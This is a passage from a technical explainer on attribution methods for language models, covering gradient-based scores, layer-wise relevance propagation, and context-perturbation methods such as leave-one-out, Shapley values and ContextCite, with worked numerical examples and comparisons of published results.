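A contrastive explanation changes the target and leaves the method alone. Yin and Neubig subtract the score of a foil, the token that the model might have predicted, from the score of the actual target, and take the gradient of the difference:

g*ᵢ = gradient of (S_target − S_foil) with respect to xᵢ.

The contrastive gradient norm is ‖g*ᵢ‖, and contrastive Input×Gradient is g*ᵢ · xᵢ. It no longer matters whether these are computed from logits or log-probabilities. Each log-probability is the logit minus a quantity that is the same for every token, so the difference between two tokens is the same on either scale.

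The subtraction removes evidence that the two candidates share. In the earlier example, "Can you stop the dog from", suppose that embeddings have two entries and that the first affects all words ending in "-ing" equally. Suppose also that the gradients of "barking" are (5, 1) at "from" and (1, 3) at "dog", while those of "crying" are (5, 0) and (1, −1). If the norm is the sum of absolute values, the plain gradients for "barking" have norms of 6 at "from" and 4 at "dog". The contrastive gradients are (0, 1) at "from" and (0, 4) at "dog", with norms of 1 and 4, so "dog" now ranks first.

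Yin and Neubig tested whether such explanations help people predict a model's choices. They showed ten graduate students in machine learning the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, and asked which word GPT-2 had preferred. For each of ten word pairs, each student judged 40 sentences with either one kind of explanation or none. GPT-2 was right in half of the sentences, so a student who always chose the correct word would have matched its choice only half the time. In the table below, erasure means setting one token's embedding to zero and measuring the change.

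| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Correct guesses when GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Input×Gradient | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive Input×Gradient | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Yin and Neubig report a statistically significant gain in accuracy from the contrast, but it is small. The 4,000 judgements come to about 800 per row, so contrastive Input×Gradient led the plain version by about 13 correct answers. When GPT-2 was wrong, which is when an explanation would be most valuable, accuracy was close to chance even in the best rows. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the misleading heat maps also shows that an explanation can help people guess without being faithful. The better reason to use a contrast is that it narrows the question.

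### Jacobian Scopes

The gradient methods so far all explain a single number, such as a logit or the difference between two logits. Jacobian Scopes, which Liu and colleagues introduced in January 2026, extend the gradient norm to other properties of the prediction. Let y be the model's final vector at the last position, just before the output matrix turns it into logits. The Jacobian Jᵢ is the table of slopes that links every entry of y to every entry of xᵢ. Computing all of it would take one backward pass for each entry of y, often thousands. Liu and colleagues avoid this by choosing one direction v and measuring only the movement of y along it:

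Influence(i) = ‖vᵀJᵢ‖.

A single backward pass from the number vᵀy gives this score for every token in the context. They propose three directions:

| Name | Direction v | What the score concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | The target's column in the output matrix | The target's logit |
| Fisher Scope | The direction in which a small change to y alters the distribution most | The whole distribution |
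| Temperature Scope | y divided by its own length | The model's confidence |

Semantic Scope is the gradient norm of the logit under another name, because the target's logit is the product of y and that column.

Temperature Scope relies on the fact that making y longer multiplies all the logits by the same factor. If y doubles in length, for example, logits of 2 and 0 become 4 and 0, and the first token's probability rises from 0.88 to about 0.98. Changing the length of y therefore changes the model's confidence, and the score shows which tokens can change that length. Liu and colleagues recommend the score for series of numbers, where the model spreads its probability over neighbouring values and no single one is worth explaining. When LLaMA-3.2 continued a chaotic series, the highest scores fell on earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one. On a random walk, which has no recurring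 pattern, later values generally scored higher. The score treats the direction of y as fixed, so a token that moves probability from "1932" to "1933" without changing the length of y gets no score for that effect.

Fisher Scope needs a detour. The natural way to measure a change in a whole distribution is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the original distribution and p′ the one after an embedding has moved,

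KL(p ‖ p′) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / p′ₖ).

The KL divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so it is at its minimum at the actual input. Its derivative with respect to the new logit of token k is p′ₖ − pₖ, which is 0 at the actual input because p′ₖ equals pₖ there. An ordinary gradient of the KL divergence would therefore give every token in every text a score of exactly 0.

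What distinguishes the tokens is how steeply the valley curves. With probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, raising the difference between the two logits by 0.1 gives a divergence of about 0.0005, and raising it by 0.2 gives about 0.002. Doubling the change roughly quadruples the divergence, as one would expect at the bottom of a curve. For a small movement δ of token i's embedding,

KL ≈ ½ δᵀ Jᵢᵀ F Jᵢ δ, with F = U(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Uᵀ,

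where U is the output matrix, with one column per token of the vocabulary. F is the Fisher information matrix. It measures how strongly the distribution reacts when y moves in any given direction. Second derivatives of a whole network are normally expensive, but F depends only on the output matrix and the probabilities, which the model has already computed. The method finds the direction u₁ to which the distribution is most sensitive, sets v = u₁ and runs one ordinary backward pass.

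If the vocabulary had only two tokens, u₁ would point along the difference between their columns, and Fisher Scope would rank the context exactly as the contrastive gradient norm for those tokens does. With more candidates, Fisher Scope captures more of the distribution than a single contrast can, but not all of it. Over 1,000 passages, u₁ accounted on average for about 37% of the distribution's total sensitivity, and the ten most sensitive directions for about 65%. Adding more directions hardly improved the results in Liu and colleagues' removal tests, so one may be enough for ranking tokens.

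### AttnLRP and changed backward rules

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also uses a backward pass but changes the computation at certain steps. It treats the target's logit as the total relevance and distributes it backward, layer by layer. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the rules aim to conserve this total, so that the relevance in every layer adds up to the logit. In a linear step, each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution. If two inputs contribute 6 and 4 to a neuron with a relevance of 5, they receive 3 and 2.

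Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) adapt these rules to transformers in *AttnLRP*. They note that replacing each step with its slope at the actual input amounts to Input×Gradient. Their method differs from Input×Gradient mainly at three kinds of step.

- **Normalization.** Before its main computations, a layer rescales each vector by its own size. Doubling the vector would leave the result practically unchanged, so Input×Gradient assigns almost nothing to the vector as a whole. AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant and passes the relevance straight through.
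- **Products.** Heads multiply queries by keys and attention weights by values. Input×Gradient credits the full product to each factor. In an example from Edin and colleagues, an input of 3 yields a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Input×Gradient gives 360, twice the fall that would follow if the input became 0. AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each factor. (The same correction turns the 18 for x² into 9.)
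- **Softmax.** With eᵢ for the scaled dot product of the query and key i, and αᵢ for the resulting attention weight, the rule is R(eᵢ) = eᵢ(R(αᵢ) − αᵢ Σⱼ R(αⱼ)), where R is relevance. Some of the total is lost to a constant term. Achtibat and colleagues accept this because softmax gives equal, non-zero weights even when every eᵢ is 0, and no input deserves credit for those.

"AttnLRP: Attention-Aware Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers" tested attribution methods by replacing tokens in order of their scores, first from highest to lowest and then from lowest to highest, and measuring the area between the two resulting curves of model output. A larger area is better. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia with Llama 2-7b, AttnLRP scored 10.93, Integrated Gradients 4.05, Input×Gradient 0.18 and random attribution −0.07. The gap between AttnLRP and Input×Gradient is large given that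 they differ only in a few backward rules.

Under these rules, LRP scores depend on how a function is written as well as on what it computes, whereas a gradient depends only on what the function computes. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the product is computed as (2 × 3) × 4, the equal split assigns 6, 6 and 12 to the three numbers. If it is computed as 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out assigns 24 to each in both cases. AttnLRP scores for two equivalent versions of a small image classifier with simplified attention correlated at 0.79. A deployed model has one fixed implementation, so its scores are reproducible, but they partly reflect the order of multiplication. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) adds that the earlier rules for transformers ignore the encoding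 of token positions and therefore break the conservation that LRP is meant to guarantee.

### Gradients that cancel in the attention softmax

Edin and colleagues found a way for gradients to vanish that has nothing to do with a flat output. Suppose the context mentions the date twice, and a head gives each mention a weight of 0.5. If the model lowers the dot product for one mention, softmax shifts the weight to the other, and the head passes on the same date as before. The gradient for either dot product is then zero, although the head's output depends entirely on the two together. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. With bⱼ for the slope of the target's score with respect to the weight on position j, they derive

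∂S/∂eⱼ = αⱼ Σₖ αₖ(bⱼ − bₖ).

Each term contains a difference, bⱼ − bₖ, between two positions. If both mentions are equally helpful, this difference is 0 for that pair, and the other positions have weights too small to matter.

The token's full gradient can still be nonzero, because its embedding also feeds the value vector, which the head weights by 0.5. But the gradient no longer includes the token's effect on how much attention it receives from the head.

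To see how common this is, Edin and colleagues searched the most important 1% of attention weights for cases where several positions with noticeable weights contributed almost equally. Every input contained such cases, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts also depend on the cut-offs they chose. In these cases, suppressing the two largest dot products together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

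Their remedy recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2, which flattens the weights, but only during the backward pass, so the prediction doesn't change. If three positions have dot products of 5, 5 and 0, their weights are about 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003. At a temperature of 2 they become about 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. The factor αⱼαₖ that links a strong position to the weak one rises from about 0.0017 to 0.019, so the difference between the two positions shows up in the gradient again.

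The full method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), combines the temperature change with a constant divisor in normalization and the halving of products. Edin and colleagues removed one change at a time and measured how far the prediction fell when they deleted the highest-scoring tokens. For yes-or-no questions with LLaMA-3.2 1B, the full method scored 0.69. It scored 0.68 without the temperature change, 0.45 without the halving and 0.36 without the constant divisor. On this measure, nearly all of the benefit came from the two changes that AttnLRP already makes, and correcting for self-repair helped less than its frequency would suggest.

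You et al. instead tried leaving the softmax out of the relevance calculation. An older variant, CP-LRP, does this by treating the attention weights as constants and sending all the relevance through the values. On short film-review sentences, its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with leave-one-out scores, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the two correlations were nearly equal, at 0.26 for CP-LRP and 0.25 for AttnLRP. They tested only BERT, so the result may not carry over to causal models.

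The two proposals concern different quantities, so they contradict each other less than they appear to. Edin and colleagues want to match the effect of suppressing several attention scores together, while You and colleagues want to match the effect of removing one token. When a text gives the date twice, removing one mention may change little and removing both may change the answer, so no single set of scores can reproduce both results. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the right choice depends on the intervention of interest.

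### Cost and access

Gradients are quick to compute. For one example on a single graphics card, Liu and colleagues measured 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass, which computes gradients for the input embeddings but not for the model's weights. If the same times held for a context of 100 tokens, gradient norms for all of them would take about 0.1 seconds and Integrated Gradients with 20 points about 2 seconds. Leave-one-out would take about 7 seconds if the runs were sequential, and less if they were parallel. The speed advantage of gradients grows with the length of the context, because leave-one-out needs another run for each additional token. One backward pass can explain the sum of the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a long answer, but a separate map for each answer token requires its own pass.

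Gradient attribution needs more memory than removal, because a backward pass uses the intermediate vectors of every layer, while removal needs only ordinary forward passes. Achtibat and colleagues describe a common compromise that stores some of the vectors and recomputes the rest. Memory then grows with the square root of the number of layers, but the method needs a second forward pass.

Like attention maps, all of these methods require access to the model's weights. Plain gradients apply more widely than attention maps because they also work with fast attention code and with models that have no attention. Methods with special backward rules work only on architectures for which someone has written those rules. Edin and colleagues, for instance, had no AttnLRP scores for Google's Gemma models because no implementation existed.

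## How context perturbation works and what it answers

Context perturbation measures how a model's prediction would have differed if the model had seen different text. A researcher changes the context, runs the model again and records the change in the prediction. Attention maps and most gradient scores instead describe how the model processes one fixed text. Most perturbation methods need only the model's output probabilities, and some need only the text it generates, so they also work on models with private weights and on models without attention.

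There are several ways to change the text. In the bridge example, someone could delete the first sentence and keep the rest, delete a random selection of sentences, or start the text at "It is painted grey" and then move the starting point back. These designs differ in which other sentences are in the context when a given sentence is added or removed, so the same sentence can get a score of 0 from one design and 1 from another.

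### Context length probing

Cífka and Liutkus vary only the starting point. Let the text be x₁, …, xₙ and the target the prediction of xₙ₊₁. With a context length of c, the model sees only the last c tokens, and P(n, c) is its distribution over the next token. The method compares this with the prediction from the longest context:

D(n, c) = KL(P(n, c_max) ‖ P(n, c)).

This divergence measures how much information the shorter context loses. It is 0 at the full length and usually grows as the context shrinks. The score of a token is the fall in D at the moment when that token becomes visible. Token xₘ comes into view when the length reaches n − m + 1, so

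score(m) = D(n, n − m) − D(n, n − m + 1).

For example, if n is 10, a context of three tokens consists of x₈, x₉ and x₁₀, and the score of x₈ is D(10, 2) − D(10, 3). The formula printed in the paper has both lengths one shorter, which would give x₈ the score of x₉ under the paper's own definition of context length. This is probably a slip in notation, since the printed formula would be correct if the target were xₙ instead of xₙ₊₁, but anyone who implements the method from the paper should correct it.

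Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "1932" and "grey", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 with the full context. Without the date, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, and the divergence from the full-context prediction is about 1.76. Adding "1932" to the context changes them to 0.8 and 0.2, and the divergence drops to 0.04. The date gets a score of 1.72, and the remaining 0.04 goes to the words before it. Scores can also be negative, because an extra token sometimes moves the prediction further from the full-context one.

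Each score is the difference in divergence between neighbouring context lengths, so the scores add up to D(n, 1), the divergence when the model sees only the last token. That token gets no score because scoring it would require a prediction from no context.

"1932" enters the context before "The bridge opened in". At that point the context is "1932. It is painted grey. When did the bridge open?", and the model may well predict the year as the answer. If so, "opened" gets almost no credit, although it shows what the date refers to. The text before a token affects its score only through the full-context prediction, which is the reference for both context lengths.

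One run of the model from a given starting token produces a prediction at every later position, each with a different context length. Running the model from every starting token therefore covers all targets and all context lengths, and takes about one run per token of the document. The runs cannot share intermediate results, because each run drops the first token of the previous one, which changes everything computed after it. Cífka and Liutkus used 318 core-days of computing, including debugging and discarded runs, and the raw outputs of the largest model took up 2 terabytes. Starting only at every k-th token reduces the number of runs by a factor of k, but each block of k tokens then shares one score.

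### How far back predictions depend on the text

Cífka and Liutkus applied the method to GPT-2 (117 million parameters), GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) and GPT-J (6.1 billion). They used eight English documents, totalling 20,672 tokens, from fiction, an online manual and European Parliament proceedings, and measured how context up to 1,023 tokens back affected predictions.

Most of the improvement in the average prediction came as the context grew from 8 to 256 tokens. For most parts of speech, GPT-J's loss (the negative log-probability of the actual next token) levelled off at 16 to 64 tokens. Proper nouns were the hardest words to predict from a short context, but their predictions improved steadily, overtook those for common nouns at 162 tokens and kept improving. This makes sense, since the last few words rarely reveal which character a story is about, whereas a page of it usually does.

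In individual predictions, large jumps were rare and often easy to interpret. In one passage from a Harry Potter novel, a woman flees the house after an owl swoops through the dining room, and her husband says she is mortally afraid of "birds". The tokens that brought the prediction of "birds" much closer to its final form included "owl" and "swoop". On average, scores fell roughly in inverse proportion to distance, and distant tokens mattered less to the larger models than to the smallest one.

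Newer models show a similar preference for nearby text. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the shortest context from which Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B-Instruct or Qwen2-7B ranks the correct next token first, with a lead of at least 0.2 in probability. In documents of up to 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens were enough for 75–80% of the predictions. But they included only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently from the full context, leaving out harder cases. When they required the whole distribution to resemble the full-context one, the model needed more of the text. Under their strictest criterion, many predictions in the shorter texts needed either a short stretch of context or nearly all of it.

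*Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) measures code length, the average number of bits needed to encode the next character using a model's predictions. In many kinds of text, code length kept falling as the context grew to at least 10,000 characters. That is roughly 2,500 tokens, more than twice as far back as Cífka and Liutkus looked. Both findings can be true, because a minority of tokens that depend on distant text is enough to keep the average falling. People who want an explanation often care about exactly these tokens. For instance, the answer to a question about a long report may depend on one sentence many pages earlier.

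### Starting in the middle of a text

At almost every context length, the model has to start in the middle of a document and often in the middle of a sentence. Cífka and Liutkus consider this legitimate because large language models usually see many texts in training that start at arbitrary points. Developers usually join shuffled documents into one long string and cut it into chunks of equal length. For models whose training data was prepared differently, the method may require extra training on randomly shifted texts.

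This defence applies to the three models in the experiment, but none of them is a chat model. Developers train chat models further on conversations that normally open with a marker for the first turn and often a set of instructions. If the visible text begins halfway through the user's message, the marker is missing, and the model may no longer treat the text as a question to answer. The change in its prediction would then be partly due to the broken format.

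One could avoid this by keeping the markers, the instructions and the question in place and lengthening only the document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues do something similar in their removal experiments, where they keep the standard chat format and delete only sentences from the supplied context. The scores then measure what the document contributes when the rest of the prompt stays the same, which is usually what the user wants to know.

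Vakilian and colleagues instead gave the model the full text and masked its attention to the earlier part, so every token kept its original position number. This avoids an abrupt change of position, but if the mask also covers the first token, the model loses the attention sink that many of its heads rely on. Results from GPT-2 and GPT-J therefore do not settle whether length probing gives sensible scores for a chat model, and the answer may depend on how one hides the text.

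### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out keeps the whole context except for one source. For an answer R to a question Q, given a context C with sources s₁, …, s_d, the score is

LOO(i) = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without sᵢ, Q).

The model processes the original answer after the shortened context instead of generating a new one, so a single forward pass gives the probability of every token in the answer. If deleting the first sentence lowers the probability of "1932" from 0.9 to 0.3, that sentence gets a score of log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the probability stays at 0.9 without "It is painted grey", that sentence scores 0. With d sources, the method takes d + 1 runs, including one on the full context.

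Users have to choose how large each source should be. Deleting "1932" alone leaves "The bridge opened in .", which is unlike most text the model has seen. Deleting whole sentences leaves more natural text but gives a less detailed explanation, and it can still change the meaning of what remains. For example, without the first sentence, "It" no longer refers to the bridge.

A high score means that removing the source made the answer less likely. A low score is more ambiguous, because the source may be irrelevant, the model may have learned the answer in training, or another part of the context may supply the same information. Leave-one-out cannot distinguish these cases because it never removes two sources together.

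### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. For a language model, the participants are the sources and the proceeds are the target's score, such as the probability of the answer. Imagine adding the sources to an empty context one by one, with each going into its original place in the text. Each source gets credit for the change in the score when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders of arrival:

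φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of other sources, and v(S) is the target's score when the model sees only the sources in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the sources in which exactly those in S come before i. The values of all the sources add up to the difference between the score with the full context and the score with no sources, just as Integrated Gradients attributions add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline.

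Leave-one-out measures a source's effect only when that source is added last. Context length probing uses a single order, from the nearest token to the farthest. Shapley values average over every order, so they don't depend on a source's position in the list, but they require a great deal of computation.

*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calculates Shapley values for retrieved documents and single output tokens. Six documents can be arranged in 720 orders, but these involve only 64 different subsets, so the model can process every subset. With 98 sentences there are about 3 × 10²⁹ subsets, so researchers have to sample or find a shortcut. *MaxShapley* (2025), for example, uses a language model as a scoring tool to assign credit to the sources of a search answer, and judges the result against the full Shapley values.

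### ContextCite: random removals and a linear fit

Cohen-Wang and colleagues take a sample of contexts with many sentences missing and fit a simple formula to the results. Their method, ContextCite, works as follows:

1. It splits the context into d sources, usually sentences.
2. It draws a random subset in which each source has a 50% chance of staying, independently of the others. A vector v of ones and zeros records which sources stayed.
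3. It runs the model on this subset and computes p, the probability of the original answer.
4. It converts p into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
5. After n such runs, it fits a linear formula, b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d, that predicts the log-odds from the ones and zeros. The weight wᵢ is the score of source i.

Converting probabilities to log-odds in the fourth step helps because a sum of weights can easily exceed 1, the maximum probability. Log-odds have no upper or lower bound. For example, probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 become −2.2, 0, 2.2 and 4.6. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call these "logit-scaled" probabilities, which are different from the model's own logits.

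An ordinary linear fit needs at least as many runs as there are weights. ContextCite needs fewer because it uses LASSO, which is regression with a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, leaving only the sources that clearly improve the prediction. In theory, if an answer depends on k of the d sources, the number of runs needed grows only in proportion to k log d. With k unchanged, doubling the context from 98 sentences to 196 would raise that number by about 15%.

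In one of the paper's examples, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite used 32 random removals, while leave-one-out would have taken 99 runs. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the results formed four clusters, depending on which of the two were present. Removing both had an effect close to the sum of their separate effects, so the linear formula worked well.

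The number of removals still affects accuracy. *TokenShapley* (2025) tested ContextCite on 500 lookups in long lists of keys and values. With 8 removals, ContextCite found the right entry in 82.8% of lookups with Llama-3 and 80.8% with Mistral, and with 64 removals it found every one. The task is easy, since a plain text search also finds every entry.

ContextCite closely resembles LIME, a method from 2016 for explaining classifiers, but LIME gives more weight to runs that remove little. A related method, Kernel SHAP, chooses the weights so that the fit recovers Shapley values:

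weight(v) = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)],

where k is the number of sources that stay and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose them. With four sources, a run that keeps one or three gets twice the weight of a run that keeps two. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared this with their own equal weights and found that equal weights identified more influential sentences, particularly with few removals. Their measure was the drop in the answer's probability after removing the top-scoring sentences, so the result says little about which method divides credit more fairly.

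A linear formula can also be wrong, and the paper suggests a simple check. The user leaves a few of the random removals out of the fit, predicts their results from the weights and compares the predictions with the actual results. If they disagree, the scores are unreliable for that answer. The check is especially useful when the sources are single words, because words depend on one another more than sentences do, which may make a linear fit less accurate.

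The check would not catch every misleading score. Suppose the context gives a man's year of birth, and the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." When ContextCite explains the second sentence, it keeps the first, so the model can calculate the age without the context. The context then gets a low score, although the age depends on it indirectly.

### When two sentences give the same answer

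Consider a longer version of the bridge text:

> The bridge opened in 1932. It is painted grey. The opening was in 1932. When did the bridge open?

Let A be the first sentence and B the third. Suppose that either is enough for the answer, and that the target's score is 1 if the context includes at least one of them and 0 otherwise. The second sentence has no effect on the score.

- **Leave-one-out.** Without A the model still sees B, and without B it still sees A. The score stays at 1 both times, so each sentence gets 0.
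- **Shapley values.** If A arrives first, it gets 1 and B gets 0. If B arrives first, it is the other way round. The average is 0.5 each.
- **Linear fit to uniform random removals.** The average score is 1 with A present and 0.5 with A absent, because B is there half of the time. The weight of A is the difference, 0.5, and B gets the same.
- **Context length probing.** As the context grows backwards from the question, B appears first and raises the score from 0 to 1. A then adds nothing. The nearer sentence gets 1 and the farther one 0.

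Each of these numbers is correct for its own version of the question. Two other situations are useful for comparison. In one, the model needs both sentences, as when one names the architect and the other gives the opening date of that architect's bridge. In the other, each sentence independently adds 0.5 to the score. The table lists the farther sentence's score first, then the nearer one's. Length probing in the table uses the target's score instead of the KL divergence, so that the figures are comparable.

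| Method | Either is enough | Both are necessary | Each adds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Linear fit | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Context length probing | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Shapley values are the same in all three situations, so they cannot show whether two sentences duplicate each other. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to raise this objection about comparing AI models. Two models that behave identically each get a Shapley value of one half, although either could replace the other.

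Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. Equal shares seem fair if the aim is to credit whoever wrote A and B. Someone who wants to shorten the prompt needs to know that either sentence can be removed, but not both. Leave-one-out is misleading here because two scores of 0 suggest that both sentences are useless. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which selects the passages that a model should keep, describes redundancy as a failure mode of leave-one-out for this reason. None of the four methods shows whether the model's heads took the date from A or from B when both were present.

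When many sentences contain the same information, the linear fit can give each of them a score close to zero. With two such sentences, as in the first situation, the best fit is 0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b, where a and b are 1 if the sentence is present and 0 if it is missing. It predicts 1.25 with both sentences and 0.25 with neither, while the actual values are 1 and 0. The scores shrink with more copies because a copy matters only when all the others are missing. With ten copies, random removal drops the other nine together only once in 512 times on average, so each copy gets a weight of about 0.002, compared with a Shapley value of 0.1. ContextCite uses log-odds and a penalty, so its numbers would differ, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues also expect it to have trouble when many sources contain the same information.

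Repeated facts are common in real documents, which often state a figure in the summary, the text and a chart. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a procedure that masks each element of a page in turn, selects the one whose removal makes the answer least likely, and discards ambiguous cases. The procedure kept 68% of 115 questions whose fact appeared once on the page, but only 37% of 30 questions whose fact appeared more than once. The second group is small, but its lower rate is consistent with the example. A benchmark built this way would contain too few repeated facts, which would make leave-one-out look more reliable than it is.

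### When the model returns only text

The methods so far need the probability of a fixed answer, which many online services do not provide. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a framework that can work with text alone. The model writes a new answer for each altered context, and a function called a scalarizer turns that answer into a number by comparing it with the original answer. One scalarizer measures the similarity between sentence embeddings, and another, BERTScore, uses the model BERT to compare the two texts. If the answer changes from "1932" to "The text gives no date" when the first sentence is removed, the similarity is low and that sentence gets a high score.

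A text-only score measures changes in the generated text, so it can miss changes in the model's probabilities. If the probability of "1932" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, a model that always picks the most likely token still writes "1932", and the text-only score is 0. In a test on news summaries, rankings from the five text-only scalarizers correlated at 0.68 to 0.95 with one another, but at only 0.43 to 0.58 with rankings from log-probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probabilities when they are available.

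MExGen limits the number of model runs by scoring whole sentences first, then splitting only the most important ones into phrases or words and scoring those. It can compute the scores with leave-one-out, C-LIME or L-SHAP. C-LIME fits a linear formula, as ContextCite does, but removes only a few units at a time and uses about five or ten runs per unit. L-SHAP approximates Shapley values by removing only units close to the one it is scoring. In a long text, C-LIME will rarely remove two distant copies of a fact together, so it should give both low scores, much as leave-one-out does.

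The automated evaluation removed the highest-scoring units, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how much the output changed. The table shows the area under the resulting curve for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and a larger area is better. PartitionSHAP is an existing tool that divides the text into spans of tokens.

| Task | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of BBC articles (XSUM) | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
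| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| Questions about Wikipedia paragraphs (SQuAD) | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

All three versions of MExGen beat PartitionSHAP here and in four of the five other combinations of model and task. The three perform similarly, so plain leave-one-out is a good choice for finding the most influential parts of these texts. The evaluation used the same scalarizer as the explanations, which may make all of the methods look better than they are. The other models in this comparison were not causal language models.

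In a further experiment, the models themselves ranked the parts of the context by importance. With a text-only scalarizer, DeepSeek-V3's own ranking scored 10.5 on XSUM, against 12.7 for C-LIME. The scores were closer on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, at 13.5 for DeepSeek-V3 and 14.1 for C-LIME. With log-probabilities, the smaller Granite-3.3-8B did much worse at explaining itself, scoring 9.5 on XSUM against 18.9 for C-LIME.

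Monteiro Paes and colleagues also showed explanations of summaries to 88 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company. Of these participants, 57% said BERTScore explained the model better, and 35% chose log-probabilities. Participants also rated C-LIME above L-SHAP, although the two had performed almost equally in the automated tests. They could see the article, the summary and the highlighted words, but not what the model had used. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the study measured perceptions, so the preference for BERTScore is evidence only of plausibility.

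### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Leave-one-out takes a lot of computation for long texts because both the number of runs and the length of each run grow with the context. With 98 sentences, the model has to process 97 sentences 98 times, or 9,506 sentences in all. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts to reduce this computation.

In a causal model, deleting a sentence cannot affect the tokens before it, so the program can store their keys and values from the full run and recompute only what comes after the deleted sentence. This reduces the number of sentences to process from 9,506 to 4,753 and changes the scores only by rounding errors. In practice, the calculation became about 1.6 times as fast.

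The program first removes one paragraph at a time to score each one, then tests single sentences only within the highest-scoring paragraphs, perhaps two out of ten. This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. These two values had a correlation of 0.97 for Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles.

A small model from the same family can process the large model's answer and calculate the scores in its place. On HotpotQA, the scores from a 70-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 with those from a 1-billion-parameter model. The small model only has to react similarly when a sentence is missing, even if it couldn't write the answer itself. But it may have learned fewer facts in training and so depend more on the context than the large model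 does.

**Screening with the smaller model.** The small model can also discard unpromising sentences, so that only the rest need to be scored with the large one. The 8-billion-parameter model's top ten sentences included 85% of those with exceptionally high scores in the large model.

Combining these shortcuts made the calculation more than 300 times as fast, so explaining an answer took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel judged accuracy by how well each combination recovered the sentences that stood out under full leave-one-out. Their results therefore measure how closely AttriBoT matches leave-one-out, even where leave-one-out is wrong.

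Redundancy can even make the shortcuts worse than the original method. If A and B are in the same paragraph, each scores 0 but the paragraph scores 1, so the paragraph's score is not the sum of its sentences' scores. If they are in different paragraphs, both paragraphs score 0, and the program may discard the only two sentences that contain the answer before testing either of them.

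## How the three scores are related mathematically

A single attention head is small enough to work out all of these scores by hand. Suppose a head at the last position attends to three tokens, numbered from the farthest to the nearest, with attention weights a = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Values are normally vectors, but here each is a single number, v = (0, 1, 5). The head's output, which serves as the target, is

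y = 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.8.

### One head worked by hand

If the weights stay fixed, a small increase in vᵢ raises y by aᵢ times that increase, so the gradient of y with respect to vᵢ is the attention weight aᵢ. Value times gradient is aᵢvᵢ, the amount each token adds to the sum, which here is (0, 0.3, 0.5).

A token also affects y through its weight. Let eᵢ be the scaled dot product of the query and key i, before softmax. Raising eᵢ increases aᵢ at a rate of aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) and reduces every other weight aⱼ at a rate of aᵢaⱼ, because the weights must sum to 1. Multiplying these rates by the values and adding them up gives

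∂y/∂eᵢ = aᵢ(vᵢ − y).

The result is positive if the token's value is above the current output and negative if it is below.

If token i disappears, softmax divides the remaining weights by 1 − aᵢ so that they sum to 1 again. The output becomes (y − aᵢvᵢ)/(1 − aᵢ), and the effect of the token's presence is

y − (y − aᵢvᵢ)/(1 − aᵢ) = aᵢ(vᵢ − y)/(1 − aᵢ).

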